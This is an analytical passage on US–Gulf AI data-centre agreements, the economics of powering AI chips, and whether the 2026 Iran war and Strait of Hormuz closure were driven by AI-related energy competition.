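The data-centre agreements between the United States and the Gulf monarchies are the best case for the view that AI drives competition over energy. The Gulf states have gas, sunshine, empty land and money, but they don't make advanced chips, and until recently Washington hesitated to sell them many. They offer to host data centres in return for the chips.

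The bargaining started before Trump returned to office. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that had worked closely with Chinese firms. Carchidi and Soliman describe the partnership as part of an American effort to draw the United Arab Emirates out of China's technological orbit and into its own. Washington could offer the best chips, and the Emirates had to choose between American and Chinese equipment.

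During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, to be powered by nuclear, solar and gas plants. The deal would reportedly let the Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. At about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, five gigawatts would run 2.5 million chips, 50 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a country under its ordinary quota. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, announced large orders from Nvidia the same week.

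Deliveries have been much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. At two kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips need 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned capacity in Abu Dhabi. Washington was evidently keeping some control over how quickly the site could grow.

#### Is the power cheap, or just available?

Cheap energy saves an AI company little compared with the price of its chips, although people usually describe it as the Gulf's main attraction. A chip that draws two kilowatts all year uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours. If Gulf power costs three cents less per kilowatt-hour than American power, the company saves about $525 a year, or $2,600 over five years, on a chip that costs at least $25,000.

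Getting a chip running one year earlier is worth about twice as much as five years of cheaper electricity, because a $25,000 chip has to bring in at least $5,000 a year before running costs to earn back its price in five years. The Gulf states can supply power sooner because their governments own much of the land, grid and fuel and can approve projects quickly. They can also help pay for data centres, and the Emirates promised to invest in American ones at least as large as those at home.

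#### Whose motive?

AI is clearly the driver of the Abu Dhabi project, which would make no sense without it. The governments involved have more mixed motives. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia want industries that will outlast oil and closer ties to the United States, which protects them. Carchidi and Soliman add that each wants to be the region's leader in AI. Washington wanted the Gulf to stay away from Huawei, and Trump's trip also produced aircraft orders, arms sales and investment pledges worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

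The agreements also fit badly with the strictest version of the AI argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner had urged American companies to build their largest data centres at home, where a foreign government couldn't seize them or steal the models inside. A government that expected a decisive AI breakthrough soon would be reluctant to put millions of its best chips in a small country within range of Iranian missiles. It might do so if it thought that electricity at home was running out, or that China would supply the Gulf if America didn't. The first reason is about winning the AI race, but the second has more to do with competition for markets and allies.

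### Oil, gas and the Iran war

The largest fight over energy in 2026 had little to do with data centres. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, and the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf, effectively closed to shipping. The world temporarily lost almost 20% of its liquefied natural gas supply. According to pv Europe's *IEA* (2026), Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency, called the disruption "the largest energy security crisis the world has ever faced" and compared it to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Daily Sabah's *IEA 2026 Review* (2026) reported that the strait was still partly closed after the ceasefire.

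AI explains neither the war nor the importance of the strait. Washington broke off relations with Iran in 1980, and its dispute over Iran's nuclear programme became public in 2002. Oil made the strait important long before AI needed much electricity, and American warships escorted oil tankers through the Gulf in 1987 and 1988. The war also endangered Washington's AI plans. The IEA noted in 2026 that combatants in conflict zones had already attacked data centres. If the Abu Dhabi data centre had been Washington's first concern, it would have had good reason to avoid a war nearby.

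Few people argue that the war was about AI. Feffer's account of a rivalry between rocks and chips comes closer than most, but it connects to the war through oil. China's leaders worried about rising oil prices and the damage to the world economy. One could also see the war as a way to pressure Beijing, since China bought most of Iran's exported oil. That would support the view that states compete for the power to cut rivals off, but not the AI account, because China uses imported oil to fuel vehicles and make chemicals.

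A better argument for a link is that Taiwan's chip factories depend on imported energy. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and generates more than 40% of its electricity from gas, and Qatar, whose LNG has to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, was one of its largest suppliers. A long blockade could have reduced the supply of AI chips, which gives every country that buys from TSMC another reason to care about the Gulf. But Taiwan needs the same power for its homes and for factories that make phone chips, and Japan and South Korea had good reasons to protect their gas supplies decades before the AI boom.

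The war may still affect the AI race. The IEA found that wholesale electricity prices in the European Union and Japan were more than 30% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while American prices hardly changed. The United States produces its own gas, so the shock made it a relatively cheaper place to run AI. The IEA thinks the crisis could influence which fuels companies choose for data centres and where they build them. Nobody has shown that American leaders started the war to bring about these effects.

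#### How governments responded

Governments mostly reacted to the crisis as they did to earlier oil shocks, by looking for supplies that an enemy couldn't block. The IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026) describes a search for new trade routes and domestic energy sources. Pakistan and Bangladesh, which depend on imported LNG, had to save fuel and use less electricity. Several Asian and European countries burned more coal. Data centres were a minor concern for most of these governments.

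*IEA* (Evans 2026), a Carbon Brief article, reports that many countries now treat electrification as a way to protect themselves, and that Birol thinks the crisis is "turbocharging" it. The article also reports that, in the IEA's latest long-term outlook, cooling accounts for 40% of the growth in useful energy over the next decade. Useful energy is what a machine delivers, such as the heat an air conditioner removes, rather than the electricity it uses. An air conditioner can remove about three units of heat for each unit of electricity, so the 40% overstates how much cooling will add to electricity demand. Still, hot weather and rising incomes would strain power grids even if AI stopped growing.

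The response to the war will make it harder to tell how much of the competition over energy is about AI. A country that switches to electric cars and heat pumps to use less oil and gas needs new power plants, transformers and grid connections, and so do data centres. If governments compete harder for turbines in 2027, some will be doing so because of events in the Strait of Hormuz.
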